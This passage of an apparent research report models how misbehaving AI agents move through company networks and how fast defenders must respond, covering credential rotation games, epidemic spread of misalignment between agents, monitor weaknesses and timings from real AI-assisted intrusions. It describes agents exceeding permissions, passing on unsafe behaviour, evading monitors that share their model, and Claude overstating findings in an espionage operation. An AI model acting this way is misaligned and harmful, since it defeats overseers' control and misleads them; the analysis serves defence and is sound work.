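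Schwartau's example is a jewellery store. The alarm takes about a second to detect a break-in, and the robbers expect the police two minutes later. The window therefore must hold for more than 121 seconds. If the glass gives no protection, P is zero and the robbers have 121 seconds inside. In an article on network defence, Schwartau calls this period exposure time and uses it to measure the maximum risk.

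In the OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues used as an illustration, D + R was at most 2 hours and 48 minutes, so anything that would have taken the agent longer than that to reach was safe.

P is the time the intruder needs for the quickest path to a target, so it differs between targets. Many agents can already read confidential data as part of their work. For misuse of that data, P is zero, and the copying can begin with the first unwanted action. A faster response then reduces the amount copied but cannot prevent the theft altogether. To prevent it, the company has to keep the data out of the agent's reach or restrict what the agent can send out.

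A company can measure detection time (D) and reaction time (R) through drills and past incidents. Protection time (P) is much harder to measure because it depends on an intruder who may use methods the company has never seen. Schwartau considers protection unmeasurable and recommends improving detection and reaction so that the company relies less on it.

### Estimating the time to compromise

A team at Idaho National Laboratory tried to estimate P anyway. In April 2005 it had to assess how much a set of repairs had improved the security of a small system for controlling industrial equipment. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, estimated how long an attacker would need to take over a single machine. They distinguished three cases:

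- The attacker already has an exploit (a ready method of using a flaw) that works on one of the machine's known flaws. This takes one working day on average.
- The machine has known flaws, but the attacker has to find or write an exploit. Each attempt takes 5.8 days.
- No known flaw is any use to this attacker, who has to wait for a new one. For an expert this takes about 21 days, and for a novice over six months.

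The expected time T is the average of the three, weighted by how likely each case is:

T = t₁P₁ + t₂(1 − P₁)(1 − u) + t₃u(1 − P₁)

Here t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the times for the three cases, P₁ is the probability that the attacker has a suitable exploit ready, and u is the probability that none of the known flaws is usable. The formula for P₁ is

P₁ = 1 − e^(−vm/k)

where v is the number of known flaws on the machine, m is the number of exploits the attacker has ready, and k is the number of known flaws in all products, 9,447 at the time.

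The weakest machine in the system had 19 flaws. An expert with 450 exploits then has a suitable one with a probability of about 0.6. The model lets an expert write an exploit for any known flaw at the first attempt, so u is zero and t₂ is 5.8 days. The expected time is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5.8, or about 2.9 days. The repairs brought the number of flaws on this machine down to 11:

| Attacker's skill | 19 known flaws | 11 known flaws | No known flaws |
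|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 55.5 days | 79.1 days | 193.4 days |
| Beginner | 13.2 days | 15.2 days | 92.0 days |
| Intermediate | 6.5 days | 7.6 days | 45.9 days |
| Expert | 2.9 days | 3.8 days | 21.0 days |

*Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2006) labels the arrows of an attack graph with the time each step takes an intruder. For an expert trying to take control of the equipment, the quickest path took 5.9 days: one day to explore the system, 2.9 days to take over the weakest machine and two days to work out how to operate the equipment from there.

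The repairs removed 86% of the serious flaws that a scanner found across the whole system, but they lengthened the expert's quickest path to only about 6.8 days. Most of the repaired flaws were not on that path, and the repairs didn't change its first and last steps. The total number of flaws can therefore be misleading in the same way as the total number of infected machines.

The model produces precise results from rough inputs. Scanners can count known flaws approximately. McQueen and colleagues called their average of one day for a ready exploit a "somewhat arbitrary" choice between two sources. The number of exploits at each skill level was largely a guess. One expert estimated what share of flaws each kind of attacker could use by looking at 20 of them. McQueen and colleagues said they had not validated the times.

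The inputs also describe human attackers of about 2004, so the model's time estimates don't show how fast an AI agent would move. An agent inside a company has a head start too, because it may already know the company's systems and hold valid permissions on a useful machine. By the team's figures, an expert who could skip the first two steps would need only two days instead of 5.9.

Another difficulty is that P is an average in this model, but Schwartau's rule has to hold for each attack. McQueen and colleagues assumed that the time an attacker with a ready exploit needs varies around a mean of eight hours' work. By their formula, about one such attack in five takes less than 2 hours and 48 minutes, the length of the OpenAI incident. A company that took that long to detect and contain an attack would think, from the eight-hour mean, that it had five hours to spare, but it would be too late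 about a fifth of the time.

### Simulating the race

Simulations can take such variation into account. In *Simulating Cyber Attacks, Defenses, and Consequences*, Cohen (1999) ran millions of simulated attacks on parallel computers, at a time when most published security models were still qualitative. The runs varied in how quickly defenders detected and reacted to an attack, how strong the defenders were, and what kind of attacker they faced. Cohen measured how often the attacks succeeded and added costs to estimate expected losses.

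The benefit of a stronger or faster defence was not proportional to the strength or time gained. Schwartau's rule may explain why. If an attacker needs a day to reach the target, cutting the response time from 30 hours to ten helps a great deal, but cutting it from three weeks to two or from ten minutes to five makes little difference. A company therefore needs a rough idea of the attacker's pace to judge how much a faster response would help.

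Cohen also examined how sensitive the results were to the choice of parameters. A modeller can take response times from real teams, but has to assume the attacker's skill and chance of success at each step. The simulations are therefore more useful for comparing defences than for predicting how often a real attack would succeed.

*A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024), from the US research organisation CNA, simulates intruders and defenders with a statistical model and checks the model against real-world data. It found that a successful intruder must be several orders of magnitude better at avoiding detection than the defender is at detecting intruders, which suggests that an intruder's task is harder than people often think.

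One reason may be that the intruder has to stay unnoticed at every step. If each action carries a 1% risk of discovery, the intruder has a 37% chance of getting through 100 actions unnoticed and a 97% chance of getting through three. A short path therefore lowers the risk of detection as well as saving time. Valid credentials probably help too, since they make each action look more normal.

### FlipIt: resetting credentials without an alarm

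Schwartau's rule assumes that an alarm eventually goes off, but a stolen key may not trigger one, because the thief can use it exactly as the owner would. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this situation as a game.

A defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a password, a key or a machine. Each has a button, and pressing it takes control of the resource at a fixed cost. For the attacker a press is a successful theft, and for the defender it is a reset. Neither can see the other's presses. A player finds out who was in control only by pressing the button, and has wasted the cost if the resource was already theirs. Each player's score is

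share of time in control − cost per press × presses per unit of time

The defender has to decide how often to reset a key. Suppose that a company resets it every δ days, and that rational attackers will steal it only if they expect more than k days of control. An attacker who can tell when the reset happens will steal the new key at once and keep it for almost δ days, so this attacker gives up if δ is k or less. An attacker who cannot tell arrives at a random point between two resets and keeps the key for δ/2 days on average, so this attacker gives up if δ is 2k or less.

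Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, worked through an example with 10,000 keys. They assumed that stealing all of them costs $10,000 and that each is worth $4 a year to the thief. The thief then needs three months to recover the cost, so replacing the keys at least every three months leaves the thief no profit. At $1 per replacement, a three-month schedule costs the company $4 per key per year, compared with an assumed loss of $200 a year for each key a thief holds. Replacing the keys every six months is enough if the thief cannot tell when the company does it.

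Even weak detection lets a company replace its keys less often. Suppose each stolen key has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing the theft and making the keys worthless. A thief who tries to take all 10,000 keys then fails 63% of the time, and the company can wait 248 days between replacements.

### What FlipIt implies for routine rotation

Many companies require new passwords every 90 days. Bowers and colleagues consider this a poor strategy, because an intruder who learns the schedule can steal each new password as soon as it takes effect and keep control almost all the time. They recommend resets at random intervals. If the time to the next reset does not depend on how long ago the last one happened, knowing when it happened does not help the intruder.

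Resetting passwords at random times is not a cost-effective deterrent when stealing them is cheap. Bowers and colleagues assumed that control of an email account is worth $2 a day and that a reset costs $17, mostly in staff time. If a stolen password costs the intruder $30, resets every 15 days on average are enough to make the intruder give up. If it costs $4, resets frequent enough to deter the intruder would cost the company more than the account is worth. The company then does best by resetting the password about every 289 days, and the intruder controls the account about 94% of the time.

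Rotating credentials often is worthwhile when resets take little effort and a new theft takes a lot. Automation makes resets easier. Restoring a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) from a clean copy takes a couple of minutes, far less than reinstalling a physical one. But a new theft can be easy for an AI agent. If the agent still runs on the machine to which the company delivers new tokens, it can read each one as it arrives, with almost no effort. In that case no rotation schedule will remove it, and staff have to shut out the agent before they replace the tokens.

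Deterrence also requires an attacker who weighs costs against benefits, as a criminal who sells stolen passwords probably does. An agent that breaks rules to finish its task may keep trying even when the next attempt is expensive, especially if the company is paying for the computing power.

The company knows how often it resets credentials and can estimate what that costs, but it has to guess the attacker's costs and gains. Bowers and colleagues describe their password figures as illustrations only. The formulas are more reliable for deciding whether to reset credentials more or less often than for choosing the number of days between resets.

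The score in FlipIt also fits some intruders better than others. Van Dijk and colleagues designed the game for attackers who want lasting control, not those with a single mission. If an intruder holds a key for one hour between two resets 90 days apart, the defender gets an excellent score for being in control 99.95% of the time, even though the intruder may have had time to copy everything.

### Paths that are not on the map

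An attack graph includes only the paths that defenders know about. Heat-ray's map contained logins, group memberships and administrator rights, but not software flaws that would let an ordinary user take over a machine. The map also went out of date, because the system checked administrator rights only periodically. A map for AI agents would need to include the agents, the tools they can call and every stored token, and it would go out of date whenever somebody connected a new tool.

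An extra arrow can shorten the quickest path to a target but never lengthen it. So if all the arrows on the map are real and have the right times, the true distance is at most the calculated one, even when other arrows are missing. One missing arrow can make a big difference. After the clean-up in the Heat-ray study, 41 of the 1,000 sampled machines still gave access to more than 1,000 others. If the map missed an arrow from any of the other 959 to one of those 41, an intruder starting there could still reach more than 1,000 machines.

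SpecterOps argues that this is how Storm-0501 succeeded. It says tools that manage official permissions could not have stopped the group, because the group used stolen credentials and misconfigurations that such tools do not cover. SpecterOps sells a different kind of tool, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the same gap appears in the build server example, where an official list of the agent's permissions would not include the cloud account.

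An unmapped path can break Schwartau's rule by reducing P, the protection time. It may also increase D, the detection time, because nobody monitors a connection they don't know about. FlipIt does not map paths, but a second way in has a similar effect, because resetting one key no longer returns control to the defender. For a thorough breach, van Dijk and colleagues therefore count only a system-wide clean-up, such as giving everyone new passwords, as a move. *FlipThem* extends the game to several resources at once.

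McQueen and colleagues made some allowance for unknown paths. In their table, an expert needs 21 days on average to take over a machine with no known flaws, so no machine is permanently safe. The number is a guess, but leaving it out would mean treating a machine as unreachable just because a scanner found nothing.

A monitor on the target works whichever path the intruder takes, but it leaves little time to react. For data that would be harmful to lose, it is safest to assume that the protection time, P, is zero, as Schwartau did for the shop window. The company can then work out how much an agent could copy before the company notices it and cuts it off.

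## Epidemic models applied to groups of AI agents

A human intruder has to take over each account or machine on the way to a target. A misbehaving AI agent may instead be able to get some of the company's other agents to join in, which would let it use their access without stealing any credentials. In 2026, several research groups adapted epidemic models to describe this kind of spread.

### What infection means when the weights stay fixed

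A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they normally don't change while the model is in use. But an agent's behaviour also depends on the text it is working from, which can include messages from other agents, its own notes, and memories stored from earlier work. An agent counts as infected if such text has changed its behaviour and it can pass that change on to other agents.

Two agents can therefore run on the same model while only one is infected. Deleting the text cures the infected agent but leaves it as susceptible as before. In the SIR model of computer worms, by contrast, a cleaned machine cannot catch the worm again.

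*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ideas can spread between agents by ordinary persuasion. Six agents shared a coding project, and the researchers gave one of them an idea to promote. After 30 turns, they counted another agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. One harmful idea spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were immune to it. Ideas also spread poorly when they had to pass through one intermediate agent to reach the rest. A brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made that agent almost completely immune. The researchers called the risk "real but currently limited".

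An infection of this kind can begin long after training. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that plans to ensure a model finishes training with the right goals won't necessarily catch it. Redwood's later article, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, found that Anthropic's risk report on its Mythos model discussed the problem, but comparable documents from OpenAI, xAI and Meta did not.

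### A model with spontaneous cases

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, apply epidemic states to sessions. A session is one continuous run of an agent, so the same model can be in different states in different sessions:

- A susceptible session has a clean context.
- An exposed session has received unsafe material but has not acted on it or passed it on.
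- An infected session follows the unsafe course and can draw in others.
- A recovered session has returned to safe behaviour, or somebody has stopped or reset it.

An exposed session may reject what it has received and never become infected. A session can also become infected without any exposure, which Wu and colleagues call accidental mutation. For example, an agent with a hard problem might decide by itself to fetch answers it is not allowed to see. If each decision carries a small probability p of such a deviation, the probability of at least one in M independent decisions is

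1 − (1 − p)^M

If p is one in 100,000 and a company's agents make 100,000 decisions a day, the company has a 63% chance of at least one spontaneous case each day. Better training can lower p, so that fewer outbreaks start, but lowering p does not change how far an outbreak spreads.

How far it spreads depends on the reproduction number. If all agents are alike,

R0 = λq/γ

where λ (lambda) is the rate at which an infected session passes unsafe material to others, q is the probability that a recipient adopts it, and γ is the rate at which infected sessions recover. This is the worm formula β/γ with the contact rate split in two, because a machine that received a working worm had no choice about running it, whereas an agent may refuse. As with worms, an outbreak with an R0 below 1 stays limited: at 0.8, each spontaneous case leads to an average of five cases in total, including itself.

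The recovery rate γ combines two processes: self-correction, in which the agent recognises that it has gone wrong and stops, and quarantine, in which somebody or something outside the agent isolates or resets it. If infected agents correct themselves at a rate of 0.5 per hour and the company quarantines them at a rate of 1 per hour, γ is their sum, 1.5 per hour, and the average infection lasts 40 minutes.

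Self-correction works without monitoring, unlike quarantine, which has to wait for an alert and a decision. A company that sees infections end quickly can't conclude that its agents correct themselves, because its own resets may have ended all of the infections. Wu and colleagues therefore want future experiments to record the two causes separately.

### How readily agents continue unsafe work

Wu and colleagues studied one part of this model, the step from exposure to infection. They built 20 simulated tasks in areas such as incident response, refunds and medical privacy, and ran each model on every task under three conditions. The model received an ordinary assignment, a direct request to do something prohibited, or another agent's unfinished work that was heading towards the same prohibited action. They counted a run as harmful only if the model being tested carried out the prohibited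 action itself.

| Model | Ordinary assignment | Direct request | Inherited work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, modified to refuse less | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The models almost never caused harm on ordinary assignments, but they often continued harmful work that another agent had begun. Three of the four were much more likely to continue such work than to obey a direct request to cause harm. A company that tests its agents only on ordinary assignments, or only with direct requests to cause harm, could therefore underestimate how likely they are to continue another agent's harmful work.

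R0 exceeds 1 once an infected session exposes more than 1/q others before it recovers. If the last column is a fair estimate of q, that threshold is roughly 2.5 sessions for GLM-5.3-flash and 1.2 for DeepSeek-V4-flash. However, real messages between agents may be less persuasive than the unfinished work in the tests, and q should also include agents that pass on unsafe material without acting on it.

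The tests do not provide a value for R0, because Wu and colleagues did not measure contact rates, recovery rates or onward transmission. Each test involved a single handover, and no outbreak occurred. The researchers also ran each task only once per condition. Zero harmful runs out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so the result is far too imprecise to estimate how often spontaneous cases arise.

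An agent that causes no harm has not necessarily recovered. In 60 further runs, DeepSeek-V4-flash inherited only part of the unsafe work and never caused harm, but it never completed the task safely. It timed out in 22 runs, and the other 38 ended unresolved.

### Several kinds of agents

A company's agents differ in what they run on, whom they contact and what they are allowed to do. In such a mixed group, a single average of new cases per case can hide an outbreak, so epidemiologists use a table called a next-generation matrix. For each kind of case, it shows how many new cases of every kind one such case causes.

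Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, gives an example with invented numbers. The paper analyses a scenario called "Order 66", after the command in Star Wars that turns an army against its own leaders, in which many agents carry the same hidden harmful rule. Matsuoka found no public record of the complete scenario ever having happened. The example has networked agents, which can write to shared systems, and more isolated agents, which still use some of what the networked ones produce:

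| One infected agent | New networked cases | New isolated cases |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The outbreak grows even though a networked agent infects fewer than one other networked agent on average, and an isolated agent fewer than one other isolated agent, because infections also cross between the groups. A company that examined each group separately might think both were safe. If 100 networked agents are infected, they cause 75 networked and 40 isolated cases. Those 115 cases cause about 126 more, which cause about 138. The growth factor per generation settles at 1.092, the spectral radius of the matrix. The spectral radius takes the place of R0, so the outbreak grows if it is above 1.

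If a and d are the numbers of new cases within each group, both below 1, and b and c are the numbers across groups, the outbreak grows when

bc > (1 − a)(1 − d)

Here the left side is 0.22 and the right side is about 0.14. In a second version, Matsuoka assumes stricter isolation and faster removal, which lower the four values to 0.35, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12. The growth factor drops to 0.381, and the outbreak dies out even though none of the four values is zero.

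Matsuoka breaks each value in the matrix down into five factors:

B = λ × τ × d × s × p

λ is the number of contacts per unit of time, and τ (tau) is the time for which an infected agent stays active. The other three are probabilities: that the material reaches the recipient (d), that it works on the recipient (s), and that it persists there (p).

Detecting an infected agent and revoking its credentials reduces τ. If the agent needs those credentials to reach others, τ is the total time taken to detect it, decide what to do and cut off its access, and halving that time halves the number of new cases. Other defences include isolating agents' messages, which lowers the contact rate, and preventing agents from changing their own startup settings, which makes an infection less likely to persist.

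In the invented example, reducing τ by 9% for all agents, or by about 13% for the networked agents alone, would bring the growth factor below 1. A modest gain in speed can therefore end an outbreak that is only just growing, but a company can't know whether it is in that position without measuring the other factors. Matsuoka lists measuring all five factors, for each pair of agent types, as future work.

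The growth factor also depends on assumptions that Matsuoka says real groups of agents violate:

- Agents share backends, the models and servers they run on, so one fault can affect all of them together.
- Their credentials are correlated, and one stolen or cancelled key may matter to many agents.
- The number of agents is finite, so an outbreak runs out of new ones to infect.
- Defenders adapt during the incident, which changes the factors while it is still going on.
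- The connections between agents change over time.

A finite population and alert defenders make the formula overestimate the number of cases in later generations, while shared backends can produce far more simultaneous cases than it predicts.

### Measured spread among simulated assistants

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured some of the quantities that the other epidemic models leave open. The researchers simulated three communities of 30 people, in which each person had a personal assistant. The assistants had private memories and no direct contact, so an infection could spread only through their users' ordinary work. The researchers planted three sources of infection in each community, then let the assistants work for up to 60 time steps. They ran each community once with each of four AI models, for a total of 12 runs.

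The infection reached 60% to 80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna and 77% to 97% of those on Kimi-K2.6. With GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro it reached 90% to 100%. The researchers worked out who had probably infected whom and calculated R, the average number of assistants that one infected assistant went on to infect:

| Model | R, infected in steps 0–15 | R, infected in steps 16–30 | Dispersion k |
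|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 | over 1,000 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

R fell below 1 in every case, even with no defense, because few clean assistants were left to infect. A company that saw the same fall during an incident might wrongly credit its response.

The last column gives the dispersion parameter k, which measures how unevenly the assistants spread the infection. A k below 1 means that most cases infect few others or none while a few infect many, a pattern epidemiologists call superspreading. Estimates of k for SARS and COVID-19 lie between about 0.1 and 0.6. Across all 12 runs, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, and the most active 20% caused 69% of the transmissions.

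Assistants infected late had little time to infect others, but that explains only part of the difference, because 43% of assistants infected by step 30 also infected nobody. The three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 others, and each was the assistant whose work was used by the most others in its run. GPT-5.6 Luna was an exception, with no assistant infecting more than three others.

Superspreading makes averages unreliable in small outbreaks. The figure of 2.12 for Kimi-K2.6 is an average over only 25 early cases, one of which caused 19 infections. Without that case, the average would be about 1.4. Superspreading also means a company could prevent a disproportionate share of the spread by checking the most widely used agents first.

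The median time from an assistant's infection to the infections it caused was about ten time steps for every model. This mostly reflects how often the simulation gave each assistant a turn. Ten steps could be ten seconds among agents that work continuously, or two weeks among assistants that people use once a working day. The number of infections grew steadily, by about one every two steps, instead of doubling at regular intervals as a worm's infections do early on. Assistants did not come across the infection very often, but they usually adopted it when they did.

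Infected assistants left behind material that stayed in circulation. In one run, a single piece of work from step 5 directly infected 14 assistants over the next 41 steps. Those 14 and the assistants they went on to infect made up 22 of the run's 30 cases. Shutting down the assistant that produced the work after step 5 would not have stopped this, and an assistant whose memory had been wiped could have caught the infection again. Spread of this kind can continue after infected assistants are cut off, until staff find and remove the infected material.

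The numbers are rough because there were only three runs per model. They are still better evidence than an assumed reproduction number, since the researchers could follow individual chains of infection. The longest chain had eight steps.

### Why cleaning may not be enough

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents. The attack completed its full cycle in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models, ranging from 40% for the most resistant model to 84% for the least resistant. The agents never removed the infection by themselves, and it survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this.

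The team then calculated what might happen among 40,000 installations if operators cleaned some of the infected agents in every cycle of interaction. A cleaned agent is susceptible again, so the infection need not die out when it runs short of new agents. It can settle at a level where new infections balance the cleaning. The share of agents infected at that point is

I*/N = 1 − γc/βc

with βc = ln(1 + ka) and γc = −ln(1 − γ). Here k is the number of other agents each agent contacts per cycle (not the dispersion parameter), a is the probability that an attack succeeds, and γ is the share of infected agents cleaned per cycle. The logarithms convert changes per cycle into continuous rates.

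With five contacts and the lowest success rate, 40%, ka is 2 and βc is ln 3, or about 1.10. If operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, γc is about 0.05, and

1 − 0.05/1.10 ≈ 95%

of agents remain infected. If they clean half of them, γc is about 0.69, and the infected share is still 37%. With the least resistant model it would be 58%.

In Zhang and colleagues' model, an infection dies out if operators clean more than ka/(1 + ka) of the infected agents per cycle, where k is the number of agents each one contacts per cycle and a is the infection's success rate. With five contacts per cycle, that threshold is two thirds at a success rate of 40% and 81% at a success rate of 84%. The formula therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that cleaning alone cannot prevent a large outbreak, however often operators do it. The paper doesn't say how long a cycle lasts, which determines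 whether operators could clean fast enough. Cleaning two thirds of infected agents per cycle would be feasible if a cycle lasted a week, but probably not if it lasted a minute.

Fewer contacts would also help. With one contact per cycle instead of five and an overall success rate of 63%, cleaning half of the infected agents would be enough to end the outbreak.

The team's tests of defences give another reason not to rely on cleaning. Isolating the agents' tools from the rest of the computer stopped the infection from persisting, and the attack never completed its cycle. Restricting which commands the agents could run prevented the harmful action, but 75% of agents still stored the infection and 70% still passed it on. A monitor that checked only for harmful actions would miss these agents, which are like people who spread a disease without symptoms.

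Written warnings were much less effective than in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues. Even the most specific warning reduced the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%. The two attacks worked differently, so a warning that protects agents against persuasion may not protect them against other kinds of infection.

The calculation assumes that all agents have the same number of contacts, although *Share-Borne AI Virus* found large differences. It also keeps the cleaning rate constant, whereas a real team might work faster once it recognised an outbreak, or fall behind as cases piled up. The trials took place on a quiet test network with default settings. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread and a lower success rate at each step on a real network, because other messages would compete for the agents' attention and people might notice strange requests. The 40,000 installations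 also belong to many different owners, while a single company could shut down all its agents at once.

### Agents that fail together

Researchers planted the initial infection in all of these experiments. Real agents may also start misbehaving at the same time without infecting each other. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* distinguishes between spread from one agent to another and spread from a shared environment, such as a code repository that many agents use.

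Suppose that each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of misbehaving on a given day. If they fail independently, the company has about ten cases a day. If they all react to the same cause, it has no cases on 99 days out of 100 and 1,000 cases on the other. The average is ten either way, but a team that can handle ten cases a day would be overwhelmed by 1,000. R0 would be zero in both situations because no agent infected another, so R0 would not help predict the bad day. Stopping agents one at a time would also achieve little while the cause remained.

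Investigators can find it hard to tell whether a behavior spread from agent to agent or arose in each agent without contact. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on separate tasks ended up on the same message board, and Wu and colleagues note that hidden communication, shared inputs or independent discovery could each explain it. Tracing contacts between agents helps only if the agents influenced one another.

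Epidemic models also use average contact and success rates that don't account for an agent's goals. An agent with a goal might approach only the one other agent that has the access it needs. R0 would then be low even if the agent were dangerous, as it is for a human intruder with a single target. The agent might also change its argument after some agents refused, so a success rate measured early in an incident could underestimate the rate later on.

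Many companies use AI models to monitor their agents. If a monitor runs on the same model as the agents, whatever misleads them may mislead it too, and it may never raise an alert. The Cooperative AI Foundation article recommends that monitors always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different model family.

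## How fast human and AI intruders have moved

All the models so far depend on how long an intruder takes to get from one machine or account to the next. Security companies publish figures on criminals every year, and there are now some for AI models too. The sources start and stop timing at different points, so a shorter time doesn't always mean a faster intruder.

### From the first machine to the second

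Breakout time is the time between an intruder's initial access to one machine and their move to another, so it excludes the time spent finding a way in. The security company CrowdStrike's Global Threat Report (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds.

CrowdStrike calls this a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which means the average breakout time fell by about 40%, from 48 minutes. Its earlier annual reports gave averages of 98 minutes for 2021, 84 for 2022 and 62 for 2023, so breakout time has halved roughly every two and a third years.

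CrowdStrike links the latest fall to attackers' use of AI, but the average had already dropped by more than a third between 2021 and 2023, too early for AI to be the cause. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in April 2026, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks.

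In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, rejects the claim that AI has brought attacks to "machine speed", arguing that attackers have always automated their work. The Slammer worm's doubling time of 8.5 seconds supports this. But a worm repeats a fixed routine and stops where that routine fails, while an AI agent can be far slower and still reach places a worm could not.

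The average breakout time of 29 minutes is close to the 33 minutes a machine infected with Code Red took to infect another. But Code Red kept spreading at that rate, while breakout time covers only an intruder's first move to another machine. The next move may take seconds if the first machine held an administrator's password, or weeks if it held nothing useful.

### From entry to data theft

Incident-response firms, which companies call in after a break-in, also measure the time from entry to data theft. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' incident-response arm, analyzed more than 750 major cases from October 2024 to September 2025. In the fastest 25% of intrusions, attackers began stealing data within 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes a year earlier, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026*.

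Analysts get such a number by working out when each intruder got in and when data first left, then ranking the cases by the time between. The 72-minute figure therefore comes from the fast end of the range, and most intruders took longer, possibly much longer. As with worms, the fast end may be more useful to a defender than the average.

Unit 42 found that the fastest data thieves became four times as fast in a year, while CrowdStrike found that the average breakout became 1.65 times as fast over roughly the same period. The two companies have different customers and measure different parts of an intrusion, so both figures may be right, but neither is a good estimate of how much faster attackers in general have become.

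Individual cases can be far quicker. In one intrusion that CrowdStrike investigated, data began to leave within four minutes of initial access.

### Which intrusions the figures miss

Both companies sell protection against fast attackers, so faster attackers help their sales. Their numbers may still be right, but outsiders can't check them against the underlying cases.

The published average breakout time excludes intruders who move slowly and quietly enough never to be found. It also excludes those whom defenders stop on the first machine, because breakout time is measured only when an intruder reaches a second one. Slow intruders are presumably easier to stop on the first machine. Both exclusions would make the published average shorter than the average for all intruders.

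A change in the mix of cases can also shorten the average. CrowdStrike reports that intruders now often move through trusted accounts and cloud services. If more of them start with a working password, more skip the slow steps, and the average falls even if each step takes as long as before.

That matters for internal AI agents, which nearly all start with working credentials. Most of the criminals in these statistics began outside the company and, once inside, had to find out where they were and what else they could reach. The bug-fixing agent described earlier starts with a token that works on the build server, so its breakout time is effectively zero.

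However, criminals move quickly from the first machine to others because they intend to and have practised. An agent that breaks a rule to finish a task may have no reason to move to a second machine. The vendors' figures are best read as a measure of how fast a determined intruder moves through companies with ordinary defences.

### An espionage campaign run largely by Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operation had roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

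People chose the targets and approved the main transitions from exploring a network to attacking it, from collecting credentials to using them, and from finding data to taking it. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and at peak times it made thousands of requests, several per second.

The report gives times for two stages of the work:

| Stage | Claude's work | Human work |
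|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness, getting in and looking around | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Taking data from a database and sorting it | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

These times are surprisingly long for a system that makes several requests per second. Unit 42 found that the fastest quarter of intruders got from entry to data theft in 72 minutes. Claude needed at least two hours for the database stage alone, and it already had credentials when that stage began. The stages don't match exactly, because Claude's time includes analysing the stolen data. Still, there is no evidence in the table that Claude was quicker than a fast criminal on a single target.

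The request rate is a poor guide to progress because many requests achieve nothing. Claude was also working on several targets at once, so each instance may have sent requests much more slowly than the combined rate. The peaks may also have been short, since 5,000 requests take less than half an hour at three per second.

The operators mainly saved labour. The two stages together took 7 to 30 minutes of human time per target. At that rate, 30 targets needing both stages would have taken 3.5 to 15 hours of human time, compared with 90 to 300 hours of work by Claude. A few people could therefore run an operation that would otherwise have needed a large team.

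Claude's mistakes offset some of this advantage. It often overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it claimed. A rogue agent with no human supervisor would have to find such errors itself or waste time acting on them.

All of this comes from a single source, Anthropic's report on the misuse of its own product. Anthropic could see what the group did with Claude, but not what it did by other means. It gives the times as examples and doesn't say how many intrusions they come from or how long Claude waited for approvals, so adding them up wouldn't show how long an actual break-in took.

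### Attacks reported in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, as CyberScoop reported. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions another case, from August, in which suspected Chinese state actors reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country. These accounts are evidence of how widely attackers use AI, but the number of victims does not show how fast the attackers moved, because a campaign against 20 organisations may take a week or half a year.

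In *Introducing SOLVE+*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, reports that a group of AI agents recently carried out an entire intrusion over several days, crossing several security boundaries. It says that multi-stage operations can take a human expert weeks or months. This suggests that the agents were much faster, but the range for experts covers operations in general, and nobody has timed people on the same intrusion.

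Apart from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for which OpenAI published a chronology, the best timings for AI intruders come from tests.

### The Last Ones: 20 hours of expert work

AISI tests models in *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company with about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of a network). The model starts with access to the network, and the attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

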